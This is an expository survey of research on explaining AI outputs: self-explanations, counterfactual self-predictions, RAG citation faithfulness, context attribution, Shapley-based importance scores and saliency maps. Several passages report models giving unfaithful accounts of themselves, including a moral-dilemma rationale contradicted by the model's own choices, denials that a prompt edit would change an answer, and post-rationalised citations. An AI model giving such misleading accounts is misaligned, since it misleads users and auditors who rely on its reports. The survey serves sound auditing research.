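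### When language models make the predictions

Explanations look more useful when the observers are language models. Mayne and colleagues collected explanations from 18 models, including members of the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families, using questions from seven public datasets. A typical question describes an employee's age, job, pay and commute and asks whether she is likely to leave the company. It is paired with a changed question about another person from the same dataset who differs in at most two respects, so both descriptions are realistic. Five language models served as observers for 7,000 such pairs.

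Explanations from each of the 18 models raised observers' accuracy on average, by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and removed 11.0 to 36.5 percent of their errors. Explanations removed about 5 percent of the 28 volunteers' errors. This difference doesn't show that people make worse use of explanations, because the volunteers judged an older model on general knowledge questions. An employee's record, by contrast, has only a few fields, and an observer can learn which one to watch from an explanation that names it.

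Even a perfect explanation could not have removed every error, because a model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have achieved a normalised gain of 77.8 percent, compared with 35.6 percent from the model's explanations.

Explanations improved predictions on average, but in roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases, depending on the model, all five observers made the wrong prediction after reading one. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car continue into four men or make it swerve into four women. It chose to continue, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men, though anyone who believed the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.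 Normalised gains were lowest on moral dilemmas, at 6.0 percent, and highest on diabetes predictions, at 42.8 percent.

The other datasets give little support to the idea that models hide biases they have learned not to admit, though this example may suggest it. When models predicted people's incomes, they gave badly misleading explanations more often if education or occupation had changed, but not if sex, race or age had. Mayne and colleagues conclude that models mostly have trouble describing how they weigh the factors that matter most to the task.

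Results from model observers may not carry over to people. Hong and Roth also ran their test with two language models as observers. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 points and the stronger one's by about 15, compared with 2 points for people. The models could decline to predict, so part of their gain may have come from becoming more willing to guess. On the questions that people also answered, the model's prediction matched the person's only about 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from random guessing. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their observers had the narrower task of judging what an explanation implied.

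### Asking what would have changed the answer

A user can also ask the model what change to the input would have changed its output. A doctor might ask this about a patient the model rated as high risk for heart disease. The model might reply that it would have predicted low risk if the patient's blood pressure had been 110 instead of 135. The model has then proposed a counterfactual edit, which the doctor can easily test by entering the patient's details with the lower blood pressure in a new conversation.

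*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested such replies from seven models on simplified data about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each dataset had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so the researchers could run a model on every one and find the smallest change that would reverse each prediction.

When asked for any change that would reverse the prediction, the models nearly always gave one that worked, but it was usually far larger than necessary. When asked what would make a house worth more than $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 proposed the largest house in the dataset, with 5 bedrooms, 4 bathrooms, 4 floors and 10,000 square feet, 46 percent of the time. The model would predict that such a house is worth more than that, but the answer doesn't help anyone find out which feature kept the original house below the threshold.

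When asked for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction, the models usually changed too little. For income predictions, the share of proposed changes that reversed the prediction fell from 97 percent without this instruction to 36 percent with it. Across all models and datasets, only 14.9 percent of replies gave the smallest sufficient change, up from 2.9 percent without the instruction.

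Trouble measuring the size of a change can't fully explain this, because o3 always picked the nearest of four options when tested directly. The failures also weren't mainly due to random variation. The researchers reworded the income task in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4 percent of its failed proposals failed under every wording.

They then read 30 reasoning texts from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found none in which the model tried to predict its own behaviour. The texts often treated the decision as if some outside model were making it. When the researchers told the DeepSeek model to predict its own response to each candidate change, its success rate rose only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent. They suggest this is unsurprising, because standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in a separate conversation.

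These failures don't contradict the gains from ordinary self-explanations. An observer who knows that a model gives weight to blood pressure can better predict its answer for a patient whose pressure is much lower, but she still doesn't know the pressure at which the answer changes. A rejected loan applicant who asks how much more income she would need is asking for such a threshold, and the model's reply could easily be wrong.

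### The model's reasons against an outside measurement

Someone can also explain an answer without asking the model, by altering parts of the input and scoring how much each part affects the output. Another paper by Hong and Roth, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), turned such scores into plain sentences and compared them with models' own explanations. Three small open-weight models answered questions about encyclopaedia passages. GPT-5-mini then predicted each model's answer to a different question about the same passage. The test used 1,204 pairs of questions, and the table gives the percentage-point gain in exactly correct predictions.

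| Explanation given to the observer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's reasoning text from before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Highest-scoring sentence in the passage | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| That sentence and its highest-scoring word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Model's justification from after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Highest-scoring evidence, rewritten by a model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
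| Highest-scoring word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

When a user asks a model why it answered as it did, the model gives a justification after the fact. Such justifications helped much less than a stock phrase that quoted the highest-scoring sentence. Having a language model rewrite the evidence more fluently also removed most of the benefit.

The large gains from reasoning text are harder to interpret. Earlier studies by Chen and colleagues and by Hong and Roth, who worked with volunteers, found no clear difference between reasoning text and later justifications. In one of the new paper's sample cases, the observer had to predict a model's answer to the question of when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and the reasoning text already stated that the passage does not mention that office. That text seems to answer the follow-up question and not the original one. If many of the reasoning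 texts did the same, the observer could sometimes find the answer in the text without having to predict it.

Reasoning text from one model also helped the observer predict other models. Llama's text raised the observer's accuracy by 24.0 points for Llama and by an average of 18.2 points for the others. About three-quarters of the gain therefore seems to come from information about the passage and the task, which would help predict any competent reader's answer.

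### Whether a model knows its own drivers better than an outsider does

If a self-explanation is only an informed guess, another model should be able to guess about as well. Mayne and colleagues (2026) tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation was more useful in all five families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 points on the normalised scale. For the GPT-5 family, for example, the normalised gain was 35.9 percent with its own explanations and 31.7 percent with explanations from other families.

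An outsider's explanation therefore provided about 90 percent of the benefit. Judging from the reported gains, observers were correct about two-thirds of the time without any explanation, so the model's own explanation raised accuracy by only about one percentage point more than an outsider's did. Some of this advantage may come from a reasoning model's ability to consult its own reasoning text when it explains itself. But the Gemma 3 models, which do not reason at length before answering, also had a small advantage.

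In a stricter comparison, researchers train both model A and an outsider, model B, on the same records of A's behaviour, then ask both to predict what A will do in new cases. If A does better, it may have information about its own internal state that B lacks, which researchers call privileged access. They repeat the comparison with B as the target, because otherwise A might do better simply by being the more capable model.

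Karvonen and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, using prompt edits whose effects they had measured, like the renaming of Gemma's parameters. Each model predicted the other's behavior as well as the other predicted its own, so the study found no evidence of privileged access. This result does not rule out an advantage as small as the one Mayne and colleagues measured, and larger models might differ.

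According to Karvonen and colleagues, Belinda Li and others did find privileged access in tests with planted hints. Both results may be right, since the hint tests covered one known cue and one kind of change in the answer, while Karvonen and colleagues used many kinds of behaviour from real conversations.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* reports mixed results from a similar comparison. When Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B each predicted how often an edit would change an answer, each had an advantage in predicting itself. But when Qwen was compared with Llama, the trained Qwen sometimes predicted Llama better than the trained Llama did. A model's general ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself. This evidence suggests that if an auditor shows the conversation to a strong outside model, its explanation will be nearly as useful as the original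 model's.

### Training models to predict and explain themselves

Models can learn to predict their own behaviour better. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on the measured results of prompt edits. Each model received its own conversation and a proposed edit, and had to predict whether the edit would change a particular behaviour. Both models improved on new cases, and also on prompts from an automated testing tool and on planted hints, neither of which was used in training.

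Training brought the models up to about the level of Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation, but did not clearly take them beyond it. On the investigations held back from training, their scores were within 0.03 of Opus 4.8's, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

Yes-or-no predictions are of limited use because the person asking must already suspect a particular part of the input, and could edit that part and rerun the model instead. An open-ended explanation could reveal an influence that nobody had considered, but training models to give such explanations worked less well. When a planted hint was responsible for an answer, the larger model's accuracy in attributing the answer to the hint rose from 59 to 68 percent, while the smaller model did not improve.

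For behaviours without a planted hint, the trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones. The explanations contained confident, specific claims about which edits would change the behaviour, and these claims were often wrong. Strong observers could presumably already predict a good deal from the conversation, so wrong claims could lead them to abandon more correct predictions. The volunteer who was misled by the comparison with mail carriers made much the same mistake.

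*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* covers a wider range of questions users might ask models about themselves. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both correctly answered a simple arithmetic problem with 623. Adding a short misleading statement to the prompt changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini. Both models answered no when asked whether the statement would change their answer.

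In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 estimated a 92 percent chance that its code for a small task would call certain built-in functions. It mentioned a way of writing the code without them but treated it as unlikely. Four of its five programs used that approach.

Raw accuracy can make such predictions look better than they are. If edits change a model's answers only 5 percent of the time, the model can score 95 percent by always predicting no change. The paper measures skill as the improvement over a rule that uses only how often answers change overall. By that measure, current models have some skill but are far from perfect. Rewarding correct predictions during training raised overall skill in three families of open-weight models.

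The component-attribution task in this benchmark is the closest to a user's question. It asks the model to choose, from a list, the part of its prompt whose removal would most affect its output. The researchers then remove the parts and compare the outputs to determine the correct answer.

However, the right answer depends on how often removing each part of the prompt changes the model's output. For the prompt about the 360-piece puzzle, a model that named the numbers needed to solve the problem would be wrong by this measure, because removing the unit conversion changed the output more often. In the pharmacy example, removing any single part would have no effect, so there would be no right answer.

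Preliminary trials in the same paper suggest that models' self-reports can give auditors useful hypotheses, though the effects were small and varied with the task. The paper advises people to test a report experimentally before acting on it, and warns that an unreliable report can be worse than no report.

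## Citations and highlighted source passages

Many AI systems cite sources. A reader can check a cited source, so a citation looks like better evidence of where an answer came from than the model's own account. Most of these systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to the user's question and puts them in the model's prompt. The model then writes its answer and marks its statements with passage numbers.

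### Support and use

*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) separates two properties of a citation. A citation is correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also had a causal effect on the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for the capital of Germany. The search program finds one passage that says the capital is Berlin and another that says Berlin has the best nightlife. The model learned the answer in training and would give it without either passage. If it writes "Berlin" from memory and then cites the passage about the capital because it agrees, the citation is correct but unfaithful. They call this post-rationalisation. If it cites the nightlife passage because the word "Berlin" appears there, the citation is also incorrect, and a reader who opens the passage will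 notice. But when the citation is correct, a reader can't tell whether it is faithful or post-rationalised, because the text is identical.

Some systems write the answer first and then search for sources that support it. Those sources cannot have influenced the answer, so citing them is unfaithful even when they support the answer. Other systems write the citations together with the answer, which makes faithful citations possible but does not guarantee them.

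The difference matters more to someone who maintains the documents than to someone who only wants to know the capital of Germany. Suppose a hospital's AI assistant answers questions about doses and cites the hospital's guideline. If the model has been answering from what it learned in training, it may keep giving the old dose after the hospital updates the guideline, even though every earlier citation was correct.

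### Planting words in another passage

Wallat and colleagues were also the first to measure post-rationalisation in citations. They tested Command R+, a model Cohere built for RAG, on Natural Questions, a set of real users' questions answerable from Wikipedia. The model received five passages per question and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short phrase that the model had cited, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and ran the model again. A bare phrase supports no claim, so they treated any citation of the altered passage as a sign of post-rationalisation.

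The model cited the altered passage in 57 percent of cases when the passage was one it had considered relevant but not cited. The figure was 55 percent for passages it had already cited for something else and 12 percent for random passages.

The highest of these figures, reported in the paper's abstract as "up to 57% of the citations", is how often one model, on one set of questions, cited a particular kind of passage after the researchers had added the model's own words to it. The abstract's wording is easy to misread as the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The figure also seems to leave out many of the trials. The 12 percent comes from 116 of 936 cases, although the researchers had prepared 1,344, so they probably counted only the answers that repeated the original phrase.

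In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (September 2026), Khan and Bhuyan repeated the test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a much smaller model. They required exactly one citation per sentence. They then took the four consecutive words with the most letters from each sentence and added them to a passage the sentence had not cited. In one case, the model had correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

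### What the control changes

The model might have cited some of the altered passages even without the added words. Khan and Bhuyan therefore added a control that the earlier study lacked. They also ran the prompt without the added words and subtracted that citation rate from the rate with them, as is done for any counterfactual edit. The table gives their results for Natural Questions.

| Passage that received the words | Cited with the words | Cited without them | Effect (points) |
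|---|---|---|---|
| Found by the search but not cited | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
| Taken from a different question | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
| Already cited for another sentence | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |

For passages that the model had not cited, the researchers could infer the control result without running it, because removing the added words restores the original prompt, and the original answer did not cite the passage. This assumes that the model gives the same answer to the same prompt at temperature 0, which is not always true. For passages from a different question, they had to run the control because the passage was new to the prompt. Across all the models and datasets in the study, the models cited such a passage without the added words in only 17 of 7,625 cases.

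The control makes the largest difference in the last row, where the researchers counted a citation anywhere in the answer. The model had already cited all of these passages for something else, so the citation rate was 100 percent without the added words and fell to 84 percent with them. Without the control, the 84 percent would suggest widespread post-rationalisation. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the sentence that the words came from, adding the words raised the rate by 13.0 points, although this figure is based on just 69 sentences.

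Khan and Bhuyan summarise their main result as roughly one unfaithful citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. That matches the rates on Natural Questions (14.0 percent) and another Wikipedia dataset (14.8 percent), but the rate on a third was 9.1 percent. On a dataset of web pages it was only 2.9 percent, so a rate from one set of documents should not be quoted as a general property of the model.

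### Why 57 percent and 14 percent are not comparable

The new control does not explain the drop from 57 to 14 percent. The control rate was zero for passages the model had not cited, so Khan and Bhuyan would have reported 14 percent even without the control.

The two studies differ in several other ways. Command R+ has about 15 times as many parameters as the Qwen model, and its standard prompt makes it choose which passages to cite before it writes the answer. The researchers also chose the added words differently. Khan and Bhuyan counted every case, including those in which the new answer did not repeat the added words. Leaving those cases out would have raised their rate, but probably not to 57 percent. For example, if 60 percent of the new answers had repeated the words, and every citation that moved was in one of those answers, the rate would have been about 23 percent.

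The citation format may matter too. Command R+ can attach several citations to the same phrase, so it could cite the altered passage and keep the original citation, whereas Qwen had to replace the original citation. Nobody has tested these differences one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributes.

Neither figure shows how many citations are unfaithful in ordinary use. The figures could be too high, because the passage does contain the words once the researchers have added them, and a model told to answer only from the passages might reasonably cite it. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge this but did not check by hand how often it applied. The figures could also be too low, because a citation that stays in place may still be unfaithful. A model that remembers Ledger's role could cite the article about him every time without using it. To detect this, an auditor would have to edit the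 cited passage, for example by replacing Ledger's name with another actor's, and see whether the answer changes. Wallat and colleagues describe a test of this kind, but neither study ran one.

Rewarding a model for correct answers does not seem to make its citations more faithful. Khan and Bhuyan also tested three models that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model to search for information, mainly by rewarding correct final answers. Two of them followed the added words about as often as the original model. The third followed them 3.0 points more often on the web pages, a statistically significant difference. The experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 7 points, so it could have missed a small improvement. It also gave the models a fixed set of passages, and they might cite differently when they run their own searches.

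### How a model decides to cite

Both experiments suggest that models sometimes choose citations by matching words. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) looked for the mechanism inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model. The researchers ran each question twice, once with a document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a sentence of the same form about something else. They then copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether this made the model more or less likely to start a citation.

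The word "Uganda" in the question was one place where copying the model's internal values from one run to the other could restore or remove the citation, even though the question was the same in both runs. Early parts of the network seem to mark a name in the question as one that also appears in the document, and later parts use this mark in deciding whether to cite.

The internal values at the answer were not among the strongest influences on whether the model cited. This suggests to van Dort and Heuss that citing may depend on a process that runs alongside the one that produces the answer. They also found that a 20 percent amplification of the components they had identified restored more than 90 percent of missing citations and left the answers almost unchanged.

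These results come from one small model and one-sentence documents, and the choice of documents may have made name-matching look more important than it is. A document about another country lacks both the answer and the name "Uganda", so the comparison can't fully separate matching the name from using the fact. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a better test.

### Scoring passages by removing them

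An auditor doesn't have to rely on the model's citations. Context attribution methods measure the effect of each passage from outside, by removing passages and observing how the probability of the answer changes. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe the standard procedure, which *ContextCite* also uses:

1. Choose a random subset of the passages to keep, with an even chance of keeping or removing each one.
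2. Calculate the probability that the model would write its original answer from the passages that remain.
3. Repeat this many times, then find the weights that best predict these probabilities from the passages present.

In its simplest form, the prediction is a sum:

*predicted probability = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ*

Here vᵢ is 1 if passage i is present and 0 otherwise, wᵢ is the weight of that passage, and b is a constant. A large positive weight means the answer becomes much more probable when the passage is present.

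In an invented example, a user asks when a bridge opened, and the model answers "1931". Passage A, from a local history, states the date clearly. Passage B, from a newspaper, states it less clearly. Passage C describes the bridge's design and gives no date. There are only eight ways to include or leave out the three passages, so an auditor can test them all.

| Passages in the prompt | Probability of "1931" |
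|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.94 |
| A and B | 0.94 |
| A and C | 0.90 |
| A | 0.90 |
| B and C | 0.70 |
| B | 0.70 |
| C | 0.06 |
| none | 0.02 |

When every combination of passages appears once, the least-squares weight for a passage is the average probability with the passage minus the average without it. This gives 0.92 − 0.37 = 0.55 for A, 0.82 − 0.47 = 0.35 for B, and 0.65 − 0.64 = 0.01 for C.

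Removing one passage at a time from the full prompt would have understated B's effect, a problem that also arose in the pharmacy example. The probability falls by 0.24 without A but by only 0.04 without B, so B looks almost irrelevant. Random removal also measures B's effect when A is missing, and that effect is large.

The weights are still only a summary. The constant b is 0.19 in this example, so the predicted probability with all three passages is 1.10, which is impossible. Researchers usually avoid this by fitting the weights to the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which keeps the predicted probabilities between 0 and 1. But a sum of separate weights still cannot show that A and B can substitute for each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues therefore test how well the weights predict the effects of other random removals.

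### Cheaper scores

Random removal takes a lot of compute because the model has to process the prompt again for each subset. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used between 32 and 256 subsets for each answer.

Another approach takes less computation because it uses numbers the model already calculates. Language models contain hundreds of components called attention heads. As the model writes each token, every head assigns a weight to each earlier token, which controls how much information the head takes from that token. Averaging these weights over all the heads gives a score for each passage, but the scores are accurate for some models and very inaccurate for others.

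Cohen-Wang and colleagues show why with a question about the shortest field goal in an American football report. One attention head gave high weights to the three distances in the model's answer, while others gave high weights to words unrelated to it. The average over all heads was highest for a seemingly arbitrary word.

Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head:

*score of a passage = sum over all heads of (trust in the head × attention the head gives the passage)*

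AT2 learns the trust values from 2,000 training examples. It removes random parts of each input 32 times and chooses the values that best predict the effects, which takes about 64,000 runs of the model. Scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run, so after about 2,000 answers, AT2 has used less computation in total than 32 removals for every answer would. Its scores were about as accurate as those from many removals per answer, but they still estimate the effect of removing text, so they share the weaknesses of removal.

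*Attributing Response to Context* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) simplifies the procedure differently. Its method removes each sentence once and measures how much the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens change along the answer. This takes about one run per sentence, so short passages need few runs. However, one of the paper's datasets averages 94 sentences per question, and the 32-run procedure needs fewer runs there. Removing one sentence at a time can also make relevant text look irrelevant, as happened with passage B.

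Li and colleagues report that their method is about 10.7 percent more accurate on average than earlier ones. They checked whether the top-scoring sentence was the one the dataset marks as evidence for the answer. This tests whether the method finds supporting text. If a model answered from memory, a method that correctly gave the marked sentence a low score would lose accuracy.

### When the model already knows the answer

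Suppose the model in the bridge example had memorised the date and gave "1931" a probability of 0.90 without any passages. No passage could then raise the probability by more than 0.10, and all three weights would probably be close to zero. ΔP is limited in the same way when most answers are good anyway.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* tests this on real models. The researchers trained three models further on a collection of cybersecurity documents, then compared the scores that four attribution methods gave the same passages before and after this training. Scores fell for the three methods that use the probability of the answer, and changed only slightly for the fourth, which uses the model's internal values. But all four methods ranked the passages quite differently after the training, with agreement between the two rankings of 0.34 to 0.56 on a scale where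 1 means an identical order.

The paper treats these changes as a fault in the methods, because the passages support the answer as well after the training as before. That seems too harsh. If the model can answer without a passage, removing the passage has little effect, so a low score is accurate. But it would be a mistake to conclude that the passage is irrelevant. The paper warns that a system might then discard evidence that a reader needs to check the answer.

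The researchers also adapted the four methods to distinguish passages whose content the model had learned in training from passages that were new to it. Each question came with three passages of each kind, so guessing would be right half the time, and the best result was 52 percent. The labels showed only whether a passage was in the training documents, and a model may use a passage even if it has seen the content before. The test therefore measured whether the methods could recognise familiar text, which is only part of finding out where an answer came from.

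Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, had more success predicting whether a passage had been in a model's training data. They based their predictions on how the model's internal values differed with and without the passage in the prompt. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored between 0.71 and 0.95 for nine models. Methods that used only the probability of the passage's text scored at most 0.60.

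That result depends on labels that may be partly wrong. Yu and colleagues treated Wikipedia passages from before March 2017 as familiar and passages from after February 2018 as new. But Llama 3.1, one of the models, came out in 2024, and many of the newer passages could easily have been in its training data. So the method may have partly learned to tell older text from newer text. Even with perfect labels, it would show only that the model could have answered from memory, and Yu and colleagues say that it does not identify the source of any single answer.

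To settle the question for one answer, an auditor can insert a false fact that the model is unlikely to have learned. For example, she could change the date in passages A and B to 1934. If the model then answers 1934, it is using the date in the prompt. If it still answers 1931, it is probably relying on what it learned in training. However, the test shows only how the model treats the altered passages, and it may treat them differently from the originals if they conflict with what it learned.

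### What highlights help people do

Many products highlight the source sentences that support an answer, with or without citing the whole document. *On Synthesizing Data for Context Attribution in Question Answering* (Radevski, Gashteovski and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such highlights help people check answers. Twelve participants judged whether an AI's answers to questions were correct according to a source text. They did this without highlights, with highlights from a weak model, and with highlights from a model trained to find supporting sentences.

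| Highlights | Correct judgements | Average time per answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 171.8 seconds |
| From the weak model | 77.3% | 163.4 seconds |
| From the trained model | 86.4% | 148.6 seconds |

People were fastest and most accurate with the good highlights, and least accurate with the poor ones. But the study was small, and the differences in accuracy were small enough that they could be due to chance. The percentages are consistent with 11 judgements per participant in each condition. If so, people made three more correct judgements out of 132 with good highlights than with none, and nine fewer with poor ones. The saving in time looks more promising. Radevski and colleagues cite an earlier user study, by Slobodkin and others, in which showing people the supporting text cut the work of fact-checking by up to half.

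Even good highlights can be incomplete. On questions that require facts from several articles, about 90 percent of the sentences the trained model picked were real evidence, but it missed about 31 percent of the evidence. A reader who looks only at the highlights may therefore not notice that a step in the argument lacks support.

In this study, a separate model chose the highlights after the answers were written, by looking for sentences that supported each answer, so the highlights could show what caused an answer only by coincidence. They could still help people judge whether the answer was correct, because that depends only on the source text. Finding out whether the system would have answered differently without a passage requires other evidence, such as an attribution score or a rerun with the passage removed.

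People may not make this distinction when they see a citation. van Dort and Heuss suggest that people who see a correct answer with a citation may assume that the model found the fact in the source, wrote the answer from it and therefore cited it. This is plausible, but they studied a model, not its readers. Radevski and colleagues measured only accuracy and time, so their results do not show whether participants took a highlight to mean "this supports the answer" or "the answer came from here". Researchers could test this by showing people an answer with a citation, asking whether the answer would change if the cited passage were deleted, and then deleting it to check.

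## Importance scores and heat maps

A system that scores loan applications or reads X-rays usually produces a number or a label without reasons. To find out which parts of the input mattered, companies and researchers often use feature attribution, a family of methods that score each part of an input by its contribution to the output. Software typically shows the scores for data fields as a bar chart. For text and images, it colours the words or pixels to produce a heat map, also called a saliency map. The weights for retrieved passages in the bridge example were also feature attributions.

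A program computes importance scores from the model's behaviour or internal calculations, so they don't depend on the model's explanation of its output. It is harder to tell what the scores measure, because that depends on how the program divides credit among the inputs and what it compares the input with. The chart doesn't show either choice.

### Dividing the credit

The best-known rule for dividing the credit is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for sharing a group's winnings among its members. To apply it to a model, a program starts with no inputs, adds them one at a time, and records how much the output changes as each arrives. It does this for every possible order and averages the changes:

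*Shapley value of an input = average, over all orders, of (output just after adding it − output just before)*

In the pharmacy example, the chatbot refuses to discuss doses if its system prompt forbids it or if the user is twelve. Whichever fact is added first raises the refusal rate from 0 to 1, and adding the other then changes nothing. Each fact scores 1 in one order and 0 in the other, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. Removing either fact alone has no effect, but Shapley values would show an auditor that both contributed.

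If the chatbot instead refused only when both facts were present, adding the first fact would change nothing, and adding the second would raise the refusal rate from 0 to 1. Each fact's effect would again average 0.5 across the two orders.

| | Either fact is enough | Both facts are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of deleting only the rule | 0 | 1 |
| Effect of deleting only the age | 0 | 1 |
| Shapley value of the rule | 0.5 | 0.5 |
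| Shapley value of the age | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Shapley values always add up to the total change in the output, which makes them easy to present as shares of the credit. But an input's share doesn't measure how editing that input would change the output. A user who sees a score of 0.5 for a rule therefore can't tell whether removing the rule would get her an answer.

Calculating Shapley values exactly requires running the model on every combination of inputs, so SHAP, the usual software, estimates them from a sample of those combinations.

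### What the input is compared with

A program that measures the importance of inputs can delete a sentence from a prompt, but most scoring models need a value in every field. To leave a field out, the program fills it with values from a baseline, which may be one reference case or a collection of past cases. The choice of baseline can reverse the ranking of fields by importance.

In an invented example, a lender gives one point for every thousand dollars of income and four points for every year in the current job, and requires 80 points for approval. An applicant who earns $40,000 and has been in her job for five years gets 60 points, so she is refused. When a model adds up points like this, a field's Shapley value is the applicant's points for that field minus the baseline average for that field.

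| Baseline | Average income | Average years in job | Score for income | Score for years in job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | $45,000 | 8 | −5 | −12 |
| Applicants who just passed | $60,000 | 6 | −20 | −4 |

Her short time in the job looks like the main reason for the refusal in the first row, and her income does in the second. Both rankings are correct, because the first row divides up the 17-point gap between her and the average applicant, while the second divides up the 24-point gap between her and the applicants who just passed.

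If she had earned $45,000, her income would have scored zero against the first baseline. Her income would still have mattered, because another $15,000 would have got her the loan.

### Fields that go together

The program also needs a rule for whether the values it fills in must fit the fields it has kept. Suppose another lender's model approves everyone with a high income, refuses everyone else, and never uses the postcode. Half of the applicants have high incomes and all live in one postcode. The other half have lower incomes and all live in another. An applicant from the lower-income half is refused.

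One version of SHAP fills in missing fields with values from all applicants. If it keeps only her postcode, her chance of approval stays at 50 percent, so the postcode scores 0 and her income scores −0.5. The conditional version uses values only from applicants who match her on the fields it has kept. Everyone in her postcode has a low income, so keeping the postcode alone lowers her chance to zero, and the two fields score −0.25 each. Changing the postcode on her form would make no difference, but if she had suspected that it counted against her, the conditional scores would seem to confirm it.

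Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, cite two earlier papers which found that the conditional version can give large scores to irrelevant features. The first version instead runs the model on people who don't exist, such as high earners in the poorer postcode. If the training data included no such people, the model may produce strange outputs for them, and those outputs still affect the scores.

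### What the scores cannot guarantee

Bilodeau and colleagues also proved a general limit on these scores that applies to every method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up separate effects of its features, each feature gets the score it would have had by itself. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up how sensitive the output is to each feature along a path from the baseline to the actual input.

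Two models can give an input the same importance score even when raising that input would have opposite effects. Suppose two lenders use models whose only input is income. Each model gives an applicant a 60 percent chance of approval and averages 40 percent over the baseline, so completeness requires income to score +0.2 in both. But near her income, one model's output may rise with income while the other's falls, as long as the models differ elsewhere in a way that keeps their averages equal. A higher income would then help her with one lender and hurt her with the other.

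The theorem makes this general. Imagine a user who looks only at the scores and must say whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases slightly. Call her specificity the lowest probability, over all the rising models, that she correctly says "rises", and her sensitivity the lowest probability, over all the falling ones, that she correctly says "falls". Then:

*specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1*

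Tossing a coin instead of using the scores would do just as well, giving 0.5 + 0.5. The same holds for other questions about small changes, such as whether the output depends on the feature at all.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Second, the set of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition, but linear models do not. In the points example, anyone who knows the baseline can divide the score of −12 by the three years' difference from the average and recover the four points per year.

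This result covers only the worst case, so the scores might still work for models that people actually train. To find out, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They tested how well the scores showed whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether small changes to it mattered. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were about as accurate as guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods that measure only the effect of small changes to the input did much better on some of the tables, but no better than guessing on images.

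People draw the conclusions that the theorem rules out. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of cancer trials by Liu and others, who took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain eligibility rules did not affect the study's measure of patients' survival.

The paper proposes running the model on changed inputs instead. For models whose output never changes faster than their input, it gives a formula for the chance of detecting that a change of up to 5 percent in one feature can move the output by at least 1 percent. With five runs, the chance is 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92 percent, and there are no false alarms. An auditor who suspects one field can therefore test it directly with few runs. The number of runs grows quickly when several features change together, and a similar test of ten features at once takes about 20,000.

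### How people read coloured words

Even an accurate score can mislead people who misread the display. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied this by showing 50 online workers 150 sentences each from English reviews, with each word highlighted in a random shade of red. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, how important they thought one word in each sentence was to the supposed model. Because the shades were random, the display was their only information about what had mattered to the model.

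The depth of colour had by far the largest influence on the ratings, as it should have, but other things also affected them. Participants rated longer words as more important, up to about eight letters, perhaps because a longer word has a larger coloured area. They gave lower ratings to words in longer sentences, and higher ratings as the experiment went on. They also gave higher ratings to words with strongly positive or negative meanings, although the colours had nothing to do with meaning.

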